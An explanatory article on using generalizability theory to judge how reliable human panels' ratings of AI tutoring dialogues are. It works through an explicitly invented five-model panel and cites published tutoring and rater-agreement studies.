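# Generalizability theory for human ratings of AI tutoring dialogues

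## Scoring AI tutors with panels of human judges

A score depends partly on the thing scored and partly on the circumstances, such as who judged it, on which task, and under what instructions. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, provides methods for estimating how much each of these adds to the variation in a set of scores, and for predicting how dependable an average would be with more judges or fewer tasks. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s for tests and observations of people, but it also applies to newer scores, such as ratings of AI tutors, which are language models set up to help someone learn. Developers ask panels of teachers to read tutoring dialogues and rate the teaching, then rank the models by their average ratings.

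### One rating task from start to finish

*LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) describes such a panel step by step. The team first wrote 49 scenarios, each setting out a learner's problem, goal and persona to start and guide a dialogue. In one, a student in an introductory Python course has a program that should count the vowels, consonants, capitals and small letters in a line of text. It runs without an error message but gives wrong counts because it overlooks capital vowels and counts punctuation marks as consonants. The persona is a student who wants a quick fix, gives minimal replies and never asks a question. The opening message is "Why doesn't this work?", followed by the code.

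Before the dialogue starts, the model receives a system instruction on how to tutor. In this scenario, it must give brief, encouraging replies that guide the student to the solution without handing over the code. The instruction also contains two threats to fire the tutor. A person with tutoring experience then plays the student for at least ten turns, five on each side, and repeats the scenario with another model. The models appear in random order and without labels.

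Education experts from a separate pool read the transcript and rate how much they agree with 29 statements about the tutor, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One of the statements is "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes." Judges can mark a statement as not applicable, but they have to give a reason. The LearnLM Team aimed for three independent judges per pair of dialogues, to reduce the effect of differences between judges. If three judges give 6, 5 and 3, the dialogue averages 4.67 on that statement, and the average over all of a model's dialogues is the simplest score for the model. The team estimated its averages with a regression that allows for differences among judges and among scenarios.

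Those differences can be large. *SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations of human–AI systems, summarizes an earlier Google panel in which about 60 experts judged some 1,500 tutor turns, with at least three experts on each turn. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.3. The judge's role can matter too. In the LearnLM Team's later *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), the educators who had played the learners ranked two models joint first for supporting the learning goal, while the experts who read the same dialogues afterwards clearly preferred one of the two. One educator wrote of the other model, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was poor tutoring. The two groups answered slightly differently worded questions, which may explain part of the gap.

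### An invented panel

The running example is a small invented panel with invented ratings. Five models, A to E, each tutor a learner in the same ten scenarios, which makes fifty dialogues. Each scenario has one system instruction, the same for all five models. Three raters read all fifty dialogues and rate each from 1 to 7 on the single statement about discovering mistakes, which gives 150 ratings. The raters are not told which model produced which dialogue.

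Here are nine of the 150:

| Dialogue | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, scenario 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B, scenario 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model E, scenario 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Rater 2 gave Model A a 3, while the other two raters read the same transcript and gave it a 5, so the low score is due more to the rater than to the dialogue. If Rater 2 also scores a point or more below the others across all fifty dialogues, the most likely explanation is that Rater 2 is strict.

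The rows for Model B and Model E are identical but can have different causes. Suppose that all five models do about this badly in scenario 7, where the learner keeps dragging the conversation off topic. Model B's low score could then come from the difficulty of the scenario or from the teaching strategy. If the system instruction for scenario 7 orders the tutor to teach only by asking questions, a learner who will not answer them gets little out of it, and a short explanation might have earned a 5. We cannot tell from the 150 ratings which cause is right, because no model taught that learner under any other instruction. Model E's low score is easier to explain. The other four models average about 5 in scenario 4, while Model E scores near 3 in almost every scenario with every rater, so it is a weak tutor, at least on this statement.

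A ranking of models should reflect Model E's kind of 3 and as little as possible of the other kinds, but a single average combines them all.

### One undivided error

The older way to judge the quality of a score is classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904. It treats every observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that would emerge from endlessly repeated measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

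reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly, for instance from the correlation between two measurements that are supposed to be equivalent.

*Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module by the measurement specialist Robert Brennan (1992), calls E a "single, undifferentiated" error term. This is a problem because the effects of strict raters, hard scenarios and ill-chosen strategies must all go into E, or else they enter the true score, T, unnoticed. Which of these happens depends on the correlation used to estimate reliability.

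Suppose someone correlates Rater 1's averages for the five models with Rater 3's. Both raters read the same fifty dialogues, so if the ten scenarios happen to suit Model B, both give it higher scores and the correlation goes up. The correlation then counts luck in the choice of scenarios as true score. A correlation like this one also would not reflect Rater 2's strictness, since taking a point off every model's average does not change it.

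Someone could instead average over the three raters and correlate the models' results in scenarios 1 to 5 with their results in scenarios 6 to 10. Luck with scenarios then counts as error, as it should. But if Rater 1 particularly likes Model B's manner, that preference raises Model B's scores in both halves and is wrongly counted as true score. The two procedures will usually give different reliabilities from the same 150 ratings, and the classical model has no way to combine them. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), makes the same point about ordinary tests, where the correlation between two sittings of one test counts changes between sittings as error but ignores the choice of questions. The alternative given in the slides is X = T + E1 + E2 + …, with a separate error for each source.

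### Where the theory came from

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published that alternative in 1963, in a paper subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". Brennan (2003) reports in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that technical reports from 1960 and 1961 already contained the essentials, and that the three turned these reports into three journal articles. One of the articles, *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965), deals with observations that vary in two independent aspects of the measuring procedure. The invented panel has this form, with raters as one aspect and scenarios as the other.

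The three authors and Harinder Nanda brought the work together in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from this book, although it could be traced to the 1920s. Ronald Fisher developed the analysis of variance in that decade, and the theory draws on this statistical method for dividing variation among its causes. The standard modern account is Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

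The mathematics grew out of a change in what psychologists regarded as a sample. In his last paper, quoted in the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026), Cronbach recalled that before 1951 test theorists paid almost no attention to the difference between a sample and a population. They began to write about sampling test questions as well as people only after Frederic Lord's work of 1955. Anyone who runs a tutoring panel can similarly treat its three raters as a sample of the many teachers who might have sat on it, and its ten scenarios as a sample of the many that someone might have written. By the time he wrote that paper, Cronbach had also come to doubt his best-known invention, coefficient alpha, which is still a very common single-number measure of reliability. Cronbach (2004) thought that it covered only a small part of what people need to know about reliability, and that it belonged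 inside generalizability theory.

### The basic vocabulary

The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In the running example, it is the tutoring model. In most applications it is a person, but it need not be, and Brennan's 1992 module gives the example of school classes. A *facet* is a kind of condition that could have been different when the scores were collected. The running example has two facets, rater and scenario. Whether something is a facet or the object of measurement depends on the purpose of the study. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for language researchers, uses language models as raters and treats the choice of model as a facet, a source of unwanted variation alongside the wording of the prompt and the number of runs.

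The *universe of generalization* is the full set of conditions over which a score is meant to hold. For the invented panel, it might be every experienced secondary-school teacher and every homework-help scenario. A model's *universe score* is the average it would get over that universe, and it takes the place of the classical true score. The investigator has to choose the universe, and another investigator may reasonably choose differently. A panel of university lecturers rating adult learners' dialogues would estimate different universe scores for the same five models.

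A facet is *random* if its levels represent a larger set, and *fixed* if its levels are the only ones of interest. A company that wants to know how its tutor will do with learners in general should treat the ten scenarios as random. A school whose course consists of only those ten exercises can treat them as fixed. The choice changes the result even when the data stay the same. In Brennan's example, in which raters mark essays on several set topics, the reliability coefficient is 0.74 with random topics and 0.88 with fixed ones. The higher figure supports conclusions only about the topics used. An investigator can't fix every facet, because the measurement would then have no error by definition, and Brennan remarks that no measurement is that precise.

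"Random" also only loosely describes how people choose raters and scenarios. The LearnLM Team composed its 49 scenarios deliberately and adjusted the mix to cover different subjects and personas. Brennan's 2003 paper concedes that random sampling seldom if ever happens but defends the assumption as a useful idealization. The same idealization is normally applied to the objects of measurement, where it is harder to accept, because five models picked for being on the market are hardly a random draw from a population of models.

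Two facets are *crossed* if every level of one is paired with every level of the other. Raters and scenarios are crossed in the running example because all three raters score all ten scenarios, and models are crossed with both. If each scenario had its own three raters, thirty in all, then raters would be *nested* within scenarios. Nesting gives each rater much less to read, but if scenario 7 scored low, nobody could tell whether the scenario was hard or its three raters were strict. Real panels often fit neither pattern. In the LearnLM study, each expert received randomly assigned scenarios and dialogues, so two experts might have few or no dialogues in common. A *G study* estimates how much variation each source contributes, and *D studies* use those estimates to predict reliability for other numbers of raters or scenarios. Brennan recommends a fully crossed design for the G study because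 its estimates can be used in the widest range of D studies.

In a *blinded* rating, the rater is not told which model produced the dialogue. Both LearnLM panels rated this way, as did the experts in *ToST* (2026), a study of a Socratic tutoring system, who used five-point scales with a described behaviour at each end. A rater who knows the models well might still sometimes guess the model correctly from clues such as length. In the first LearnLM study, the average tutor turn ranged from 130 words for one model to 179 for another.

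All 150 ratings in the running example are blinded, so they can't show how seeing the model's name would affect scores. Whether the name is displayed is therefore a *hidden facet*, a condition that stays the same throughout a study, so its effect can't be separated from the thing being measured. The NCME slides call this "the problem of one" and warn that it biases the resulting reliability figures. If the same three raters scored the same fifty dialogues with the model's name printed at the top of each, the same calculation would produce a coefficient, perhaps a higher one. But that coefficient might partly reflect how far the raters agree about the names, rather than only how dependably the panel tells better tutoring from worse. No published study appears to have computed these coefficients for one tutoring panel both with and without names, so the argument here relies on derivation and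 on experiments in related settings.

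## Variance components and the two reliability coefficients

Each rating in the invented panel depends on the model, the scenario and the rater, and also on how particular models, scenarios and raters combine. Generalizability theory writes the rating as a sum of these influences. With m for the model, p for the scenario (from "prompt", the usual word in this literature) and r for the rater, a single rating X is

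X = μ + m + p + r + mp + mr + pr + e

The first term, μ, is the grand mean, the average over all models, scenarios and raters. Every other term is an effect, a positive or negative number of scale points. The single letters are main effects, the pairs are two-way interactions, and e is the residual, the part of the rating that the other terms don't account for.

Rater 2 gave Model A a 3 in scenario 1. Suppose the grand mean is 3.8, Model A is 0.2 points better than average, scenario 1 is 0.3 points easier than average, and Rater 2 is 0.7 points stricter. Together, these give an expected score of 3.6. The remaining −0.6 comes from the interactions and the residual.

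### What the seven components mean

To judge a panel, an investigator needs to know how widely each kind of effect varies, more than the size of any one effect. That spread, expressed as a variance, is the variance component. The model treats the effects as uncorrelated, so the seven components add up to the variance of a single rating. Here are the invented values for the running example, in squared scale points:

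| Component | Value | Share of total | Meaning for tutoring scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, model | .20 | 10% | Some models tutor better than others across all scenarios and raters |
| p, scenario | .15 | 8% | Some scenarios bring lower ratings for every model |
| r, rater | .30 | 15% | Some raters are stricter than others with every model |
| mp, model × scenario | .25 | 13% | The order of the models changes from scenario to scenario |
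| mr, model × rater | .10 | 5% | The order of the models changes from rater to rater |
| pr, scenario × rater | .05 | 3% | Raters disagree about which scenarios deserve low ratings, whichever model is tutoring |
| e, residual | .90 | 46% | The three-way interaction, plus noise |

The first component is the variance of the models' universe scores. Its square root, .45 points, is their standard deviation. For example, universe scores of 4.0 for Models A to D and 3.0 for Model E have a variance of .20.

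Universe-score variance includes the effect of anything that raises a model's ratings everywhere, whether or not it is good teaching. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this with simulated ratings of learners' written requests, in which language-model raters reward length and human raters do not. The universe-score variance, which is treated as signal, was 1.089 for the language-model raters and 0.871 for the human raters, and length accounted for part of the language-model figure.

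The counterpart of the model × scenario component, person × task, is often large in tests where people perform a task. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) analyses a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks and three raters scored each student's written answers from 0 to 4. The student component was .298 and the student × task component was .493, so the students' ranking changed a great deal from task to task. Excluding the three-way term, the three components involving raters were all .003 or less, which Brennan attributes to well-defined scoring rules and good training.

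In a tutoring panel, this component also includes chance variation between transcripts. The invented panel has only one dialogue for each model and scenario. If the person playing the learner had typed something else, Model B might have done better in scenario 7. All three raters read the same transcript, so a dialogue that went badly by chance lowers all three ratings and can't be distinguished from a poor match between Model B and that scenario. The panel in *LearnLM* collected 2,360 conversations in 49 scenarios, about 48 per scenario, and repeated conversations of this kind make it possible to separate the two effects.

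Rater 1's liking for Model B's manner is part of the model × rater component. The invented value for this component is half that of the model component, which is within the range found for human raters. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) calculated the same ratio for ratings of a set of machine-written article summaries and found .34 for experts and .67 for crowd workers. For language models judging the same kind of material, the ratio was between .07 and .13.

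The residual accounts for almost half the variance of a single rating. Because each rater scores each dialogue only once, the residual combines a rater's stable reaction to a particular dialogue with temporary effects such as tiredness. For example, Rater 3 may have scored Model C low on scenario 6 because of a lasting objection to how it handled the scenario, or because Rater 3 was tired that afternoon. Separating these effects would require the same rater to score the same dialogue again.

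### Ranking the models and judging their level

A model's score is an average over several scenarios and raters, so the effects of individual scenarios and raters partly cancel. In a fully crossed design, the variance of an effect is divided by the number of scenarios, n_p, if the effect changes with the scenario, by the number of raters, n_r, if it changes with the rater, and by n_p × n_r if it changes with both. The variance component for models is not divided, because averaging over raters doesn't make the models more alike.

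*Relative error* is the error that affects comparisons between models. Its variance is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(mr)/n_r + σ²(e)/(n_p × n_r)

*Absolute error* is the whole difference between a model's observed average and its universe score. Its variance has three more terms:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(p)/n_p + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(pr)/(n_p × n_r)

Each of the two reliability coefficients compares the universe-score variance with one of these errors. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error, and the dependability coefficient uses absolute error:

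Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

With ten scenarios and three raters, the running example gives

σ²(δ) = .25/10 + .10/3 + .90/30 = .025 + .033 + .030 = .088

Eρ² = .20 / (.20 + .088) = .69

σ²(Δ) = .088 + .15/10 + .30/3 + .05/30 = .088 + .015 + .100 + .002 = .205

Φ = .20 / (.20 + .205) = .49

The same 150 ratings are therefore moderately reliable for ranking the five models but poor for measuring how good any one of them is. Most of this gap comes from differences in how strict the raters are. Rater 2 is 0.7 points stricter than average, which lowers every model's average over the three raters by 0.23 points. This cancels when one model's average is subtracted from another's, because both contain it. The difficulty of the ten scenarios also cancels, because all five models faced the same ones, as does any rater's harshness about a particular scenario. Relative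 error includes only the effects that differ between models.

Now suppose a school will buy any tutor whose universe score is at least 4. Model A's universe score is exactly 4.0, but a panel that includes Rater 2 will tend to score it below 4, while a panel of three lenient raters would score it above 4. Rater severity does not cancel here, because the school is comparing the panel's average with a fixed number. The rater severity term, .30/3 = .100, is nearly half of the absolute error.

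Rater severity cancels only if the same raters score every model. If each model had its own three raters, with the ten scenarios still shared, a strict trio would lower only its own model's scores. Relative error would rise from .088 to .190, and Eρ² would fall to .51. Comparisons between separate studies have the same problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends Φ for comparing scores across studies that used different prompts, as well as for fixed pass marks. If next year's panel has different raters and scenarios, a comparison between a new model's average from that panel and Model A's average from this one has to count all the error in both averages.

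According to the NCME slides, Eρ² is the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores, so a coefficient of .69 means the correlation for this panel would be about .83. The coefficient is also roughly the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of a second panel with three new raters and ten new scenarios, although with only five models the actual correlation could be far from .69.

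The components also show how much the two classical procedures from the first section would overestimate reliability. Correlating one rater's ten-scenario averages with another's should give about .54, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rater is .48. The difference comes from the model × scenario term. Correlating scenarios 1 to 5 with scenarios 6 to 10, averaged over the three raters, should give about .68, but the correct value for five scenarios is .58. Here the difference comes from the model × rater term.

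### Planning a larger panel

A D study applies the same formulas to different numbers of scenarios and raters. It needs no new ratings, but it assumes that the estimated variance components are about right and that the new raters and scenarios are of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose the panel's organizers can collect 90 ratings per model, three times as many as before. They could triple the number of scenarios or the number of raters.

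| Design | Ratings per model | Dialogues needed | Relative error | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 3 raters | 30 | 50 | .088 | .69 | .49 |
| 30 scenarios, 3 raters | 90 | 150 | .052 | .79 | .56 |
| 10 scenarios, 9 raters | 90 | 50 | .046 | .81 | .68 |
| 15 scenarios, 6 raters | 90 | 75 | .043 | .82 | .66 |

With 30 scenarios and three raters, the model × scenario term shrinks to .008 and the residual to .010, but the model × rater term stays at .033, almost two thirds of the error. If one of the three raters favors Model B, that bias will show in all 30 scenarios. With ten scenarios and nine raters, the model × rater term falls to .011, and the model × scenario term becomes the largest, still at .025. Even if all nine raters agree perfectly, Model B can score too high because the ten scenarios happen to suit it.

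The best split of the 90 ratings lies between these two. The residual term is .010 however the ratings are divided, so only the two interaction terms depend on the split. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when the ratio of scenarios to raters matches the ratio of the two components. Here that ratio is .25 to .10, which gives 15 scenarios and six raters. The gain over ten scenarios and nine raters is small, though, and the design needs 25 more dialogues, each with someone playing the learner for at least ten turns. If collecting dialogues costs much more than rating them, the design with ten scenarios and nine raters is the better choice.

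The choice is much clearer for judging a model's level. With the same number of ratings, nine raters give a Φ of .68 and three give .56, because rater severity counts as error again. A Φ of .80 would take about 30 scenarios and 12 raters, or 360 ratings per model.

Each facet also sets a ceiling on reliability that adding more of the other can't raise. As the number of scenarios grows without limit, every term in relative error vanishes except σ²(mr)/n_r. Eρ² therefore stays below .20/(.20 + .10) = .67 with one rater, below .80 with two, and below .86 with three. Anand derived this ceiling for benchmarks judged by language models and measured it with 42 AI systems and nine judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling for a single judge was .60. It rose to .80 when Anand left out three judges, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. The ceiling therefore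 depends on who counts as an acceptable rater, which is part of the universe of generalization.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a related fault in ordinary confidence intervals. In simulations, intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt wording contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because adding items narrowed the intervals without reducing the error from the choice of judge.

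The science assessment that Brennan analyses shows the opposite pattern from the tutoring example, because its raters barely differed. Five tasks with three raters each gave an Eρ² of .73, while ten tasks with one rater each gave .82, even though this reduced the ratings per student from fifteen to ten. No general rule about raters and tasks could cover both cases, so an investigator has to estimate the variance components before deciding whether to spend money on more raters or more tasks.

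Repeating a measurement under the same conditions is usually the least efficient way to raise reliability. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a single rating by one language model with one prompt had an Eρ² of .74. Five runs of that combination raised it to .78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to .88. Messing's D study of a safety benchmark also found quickly diminishing returns. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% with nine times as many measurements. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would take 120 times as many measurements and cut the error by only another 5%.

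A D study can change the structure of a panel as well as its size. Suppose the organizers keep ten scenarios and three ratings per dialogue but recruit thirty raters, three for each scenario. Each rater reads only five dialogues, one per model. Under the NCME slides' rules for converting the variance components, this design raises Eρ² from .69 to .77 and Φ from .49 to .70 without adding ratings, because the tastes and standards of thirty people average out better than those of three. The drawback, as usual with nesting, is that a scenario's difficulty can't be separated from the strictness of its three raters.

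These formulas assume that averaging over k raters divides the rater terms by k. Anand tested this by combining the language-model judges into teams of two or three, treating each team's average as a single judge, and re-estimating the system × judge component. The estimates were between .93 and 1.11 times the predicted values, with a median ratio of 1.01. The assumption may hold less well for human raters, because someone who has to read 150 dialogues instead of 50 may become careless, and the formulas don't account for that.

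### When the models are equally good

Suppose that all five models have the same universe score. The variance component for models is then zero, and so is Eρ², whatever the size of the error. (In practice an estimate will be a little above or below zero.) With 30 raters and 100 scenarios, relative error would fall to .006, and the study could usually detect a difference of about 0.3 points between two models. It would show convincingly that the five are about equally good, even though its generalizability coefficient would still be zero.

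The coefficient is low in this case because there are no differences to rank. Eρ² measures how well a panel separates a particular group of models, so it depends on the group as much as on the panel. If the universe scores in the running example are 4.0 for Models A to D and 3.0 for Model E, the variance component of .20 is entirely due to Model E. Removing Model E lowers Eρ² from .69 to zero, while replacing it with a model that scores 2.0 raises the component to .80 and Eρ² to .90. Neither change affects the accuracy of the ratings or the panel's ability to tell A from B. Someone who sees .69 beside a ranking of the five models could easily take it as support for the order of the top four, which here would be entirely due to chance.

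This matters because buyers mostly compare good models with other good models. Anand recalculated the components for only the ten most advanced models in the study. On MT-Bench, the share of variance due to the system fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. On a set of questions Anand had selected because they separated systems well, it fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. On a third set, Arena-Hard, it fell much less, from 19.2% to 15.7%. A single judge would put two adjacent systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

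Something similar seems to happen when people mark exams. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four human raters marked ten physics exams, and their intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient of the same family, was .88. It was .92 among the seven very good or very bad exams and .28 among the three middling ones. The formula predicts some of that drop for exams of similar quality. The paper attributes the drop to raters having trouble with partly correct answers, which would be a real increase in error. Telling the two explanations apart would require more than three exams and an estimate of the error variance, because a coefficient alone can't separate them.

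Raters who vary less don't necessarily give more reliable scores. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI raters of essays. The AI raters showed less variability, but with two tasks and two raters their generalizability coefficient was .71, compared with .81 for the humans. The coefficient measures the differences between essays relative to error, so it can fall even when the error shrinks, if the differences shrink proportionally more.

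### The error in scale points

The remedy is to report the error on the rating scale as well. The difference between two models' averages contains the relative error of both, so its standard error is

√(2 × .088) = .42 points

This formula doesn't include the variance component for models, so the figure stays at .42 however much the five models differ. A difference between two models chosen in advance must exceed about 1.96 × .42 = .82 points to be significant at the 5% level. Model E's gap of one point is significant, but a gap of 0.3 points between A and B is not, and a buyer who knows this will choose between them on price. Testing the largest of the ten possible gaps after seeing the results requires a stricter threshold.

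The gains from larger designs look smaller in these units. The standard error falls to .32 with thirty scenarios and three raters, and to .30 with ten scenarios and nine raters. Tripling the number of ratings would therefore lower the threshold for a significant difference from about 0.8 points to about 0.6. If universe scores are normally distributed with a variance of .20, half of all pairs of models differ by less than 0.43 points, so even the larger designs would find no significant difference between many pairs.

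Published comparisons often fall below such a threshold. Anand collected 17 improvements that papers had reported on MT-Bench. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, the median improvement was 0.17 points. The smallest detectable difference for one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions, calculated in the same way as the .82 above, was 0.54 points, and all 17 improvements were smaller. Anand measured this threshold with a general-purpose scoring rubric. The benchmark's own rubric gives a somewhat lower threshold, but the median improvement is still far below it.

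The standard error also has a practical advantage over Eρ², which depends directly on the variance component for models. That component is the hardest to estimate because it rests on only as many observations as there are models. In Anand's data, with 42 systems, the uncertainty in the component was more than 100% of its value, while the uncertainty in the smallest detectable difference was about 7%. With only five models, the uncertainty in the component would probably be even larger.

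Reporting error in scale points can also mislead. If the three raters gave every dialogue a 4, the standard error would be zero and the ratings would be useless. Anand found a milder case of this. The questions selected for separating systems were better at telling systems apart than the same number of MT-Bench questions, even though their smallest detectable difference was about twice as large (1.24 points, compared with 0.63). The systems' scores were much more spread out on the selected questions, so the detectable difference was 1.77 standard deviations of those scores, compared with 2.67 for MT-Bench.

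Brennan advises always reporting the estimated variance components, and says it often makes sense to report both the error variance and the coefficient. A school might want to check one tutor against a standard, using six of its own raters and twenty scenarios from its own courses. It can't calculate the Φ it needs from a published Eρ² of .69, but it can do so in a few lines from the seven variance components if its raters and scenarios resemble those in the study.

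## Rater effects

In the invented panel, Rater 2 gave Model A a 3 in scenario 1, while the other two raters gave it a 5. There are four possible reasons. Rater 2 may be strict with every model, may dislike how Model A teaches, may think none of the five models handled the learner in scenario 1 well, or may be inconsistent and would give the same transcript a 5 next week.

### Four kinds of disagreement

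The other ratings help to tell these apart. Severity (r) shows up in Rater 2's average over all fifty dialogues. If Rater 2 has a low opinion of Model A (mr), the ten Model A dialogues will score low even after we allow for severity. Rater 2's opinion of scenario 1 (pr) affects the ratings of all five dialogues in that scenario. Inconsistency is part of the residual (e), and we can't isolate it from these ratings.

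The invented variance components give the variance that each kind adds to one model's average:

| Kind of disagreement | 10 scenarios, 3 raters | 30 scenarios, 3 raters | 10 scenarios, 9 raters | Can change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (r) | .100 | .100 | .033 | No |
| Opinions of models (mr) | .033 | .033 | .011 | Yes |
| Opinions of scenarios (pr) | .002 | .001 | .001 | No |
| Residual, including inconsistency (e) | .030 | .010 | .010 | Yes |

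Adding raters reduces all four rater effects. Adding scenarios does not change the effects of severity or opinions of models, because both stay the same when the same raters score new dialogues. The last column applies when every rater scores every dialogue, so severity and opinions of scenarios affect all five models equally.

Raters' opinions of particular models are the hardest of the four effects to deal with, because they change the ranking and adding scenarios doesn't help. For example, Models A and B might have the same universe score. If Raters 1 and 2 each favor Model B by 0.6 points and Rater 3 has no preference, Model B will average about 0.4 points higher, however many scenarios there are.

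### What agreement indices measure

Evaluations of AI tutors usually report an index of agreement between raters rather than variance components. Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is between ratings of the same dialogue, and the expected disagreement is between ratings paired at random. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, which are usually dialogues in a tutoring study.

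In the running example, the variance between dialogues is the sum of the variances for the model, the scenario and their interaction, .20 + .15 + .25 = .60. The total variance of a single rating is 1.95, so the intraclass correlation is .60/1.95 = .31 if differences in rater severity count as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, would also be about .3. Both values describe one rating of one dialogue, and many readers would call them poor. The same panel has a generalizability coefficient of .69 for ranking the models when each model's score is the average of thirty ratings.

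Raters can also agree closely and still rank the models poorly. If the three raters always gave identical scores, alpha would be 1, but with only one scenario Eρ² would be .20/(.20 + .25) = .44, because the order of the models would depend heavily on the scenario used. Two thirds of the variance counted as signal in alpha here comes from the scenarios and from how particular models suit them.

Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, showed how much this matters in practice. They took videos of eight middle-school mathematics teachers, three lessons each, and had nine raters score all 24 lessons on a three-point scale. (A tenth rater failed the qualifying test.) The scores covered three aspects of teaching, and the variance divided as follows:

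| Source | Richness of the mathematics | Errors and imprecision | Student participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 43% | 32% | 33% |
| Lessons within teachers | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Rater severity | 6% | 13% | 29% |
| Teacher × rater | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Residual | 33% | 40% | 31% |

On student participation, the raters differed greatly in severity, but the estimated teacher × rater component was zero. With three lessons and two raters, student participation had the highest generalizability coefficient of the three aspects (.81), which applies when scores are used to rank teachers, and the lowest dependability coefficient (.60), which applies when scores are compared with a fixed standard. Percent agreement would have been a poor guide to either coefficient because it doesn't distinguish a stricter rater from one who ranks the teachers differently.

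The results for individual items show the problem with relying on agreement more directly. Raters agreed 69% of the time about teachers' use of visual and other representations, but differences between teachers accounted for less than 1% of the variance in that item. Raters agreed only 55% of the time about teachers' mathematical language, yet teacher differences accounted for 42% of the variance. The two items with the highest agreement, major errors (85%) and developing generalizations (83%), also did little to distinguish teachers, with teacher differences accounting for 13% and 0% of the variance. Both were rare in the lessons, so most of the agreement probably came from two raters marking them absent. Keeping only items with at least 80% agreement, a common threshold, would have retained these two and dropped mathematical language, the best item in its group.

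Hill and colleagues also used the variance shares to find out what was wrong with particular items. Rater severity accounted for 21% of the variance in the item on mathematical explanations. The team confirmed in interviews that raters understood the item differently, and changed the training. The percentages are less dependable than the argument because they come from eight teachers chosen to differ in mathematical knowledge, which probably increased the teachers' share of the variance.

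Chance correction solves part of the problem with rare behaviors, but an agreement index still doesn't measure how well raters distinguish teachers. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) analyzed ratings by 63 experts who used the same observation scheme in about 300 elementary mathematics classrooms, and also trained language models to predict such ratings from lesson transcripts. On the quality of teachers' explanations, the models' ratings correlated .46 with a randomly chosen expert's, compared with .27 between two experts. The models did better than the experts by that standard, but their generalizability coefficient for distinguishing teachers on this item was zero, while the experts' was .15. Hardy suspects that the models learned ways of speaking that go with high scores in a lesson but aren't specific to good explanations.

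Across all items, the coefficient was .114 for the experts, .106 for the trained models and .007 for GPT models that another team prompted in 2023. The experts' coefficient is low partly because it describes single ratings, which schools should not use alone. The GPT result is too old to be good evidence about current models.

### Agreement about AI tutors

The alpha of about 0.3 from Google's early panel comes from *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), which compared two models that are now long out of date. Alpha was .359 for turns by LearnLM-Tutor and .325 for turns by Gemini 1.0. The team calculated alpha separately for each model, so neither figure reflects differences between them or shows how well the panel could tell them apart. The panel did find LearnLM-Tutor significantly better at keeping students engaged.

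Agreement also varied widely across the nine teaching moves that the experts looked for, which the overall figures don't show. Alpha was about .66 for explaining concepts and .55 to .66 for keeping the student participating, but close to zero for inspiring interest, monitoring motivation and identifying the student's goal. Perhaps experts can see a tutor ask a question more easily than they can judge whether it aroused interest, although that doesn't explain why they disagreed about identifying a goal. The experts first had to decide whether a move was appropriate at that point in the conversation, and then whether the tutor had made it, so they could disagree at either step.

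Alpha can also be low because the ratings vary little. If nearly every dialogue gets a 4 or a 5, two raters will often match by chance, and alpha can be low even though they never differ by more than a point. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a tutoring study, therefore reports the percentage of ratings that were 4 or 5 next to each alpha. This is sensible when rating current tutors, which may all score near the top of the scale.

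### Two samples or two universes

Adding raters brings a model's average closer to its universe score, but only for the universe those raters represent. The *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* study tested models from early 2025 with two groups of raters. In the first stage, 189 educators played learners in 1,333 match-ups between models. In the second, 206 educators and experts read the conversations and made 4,306 assessments, about three per match-up. The role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o joint first for supporting the learning goal, while the reviewers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro.

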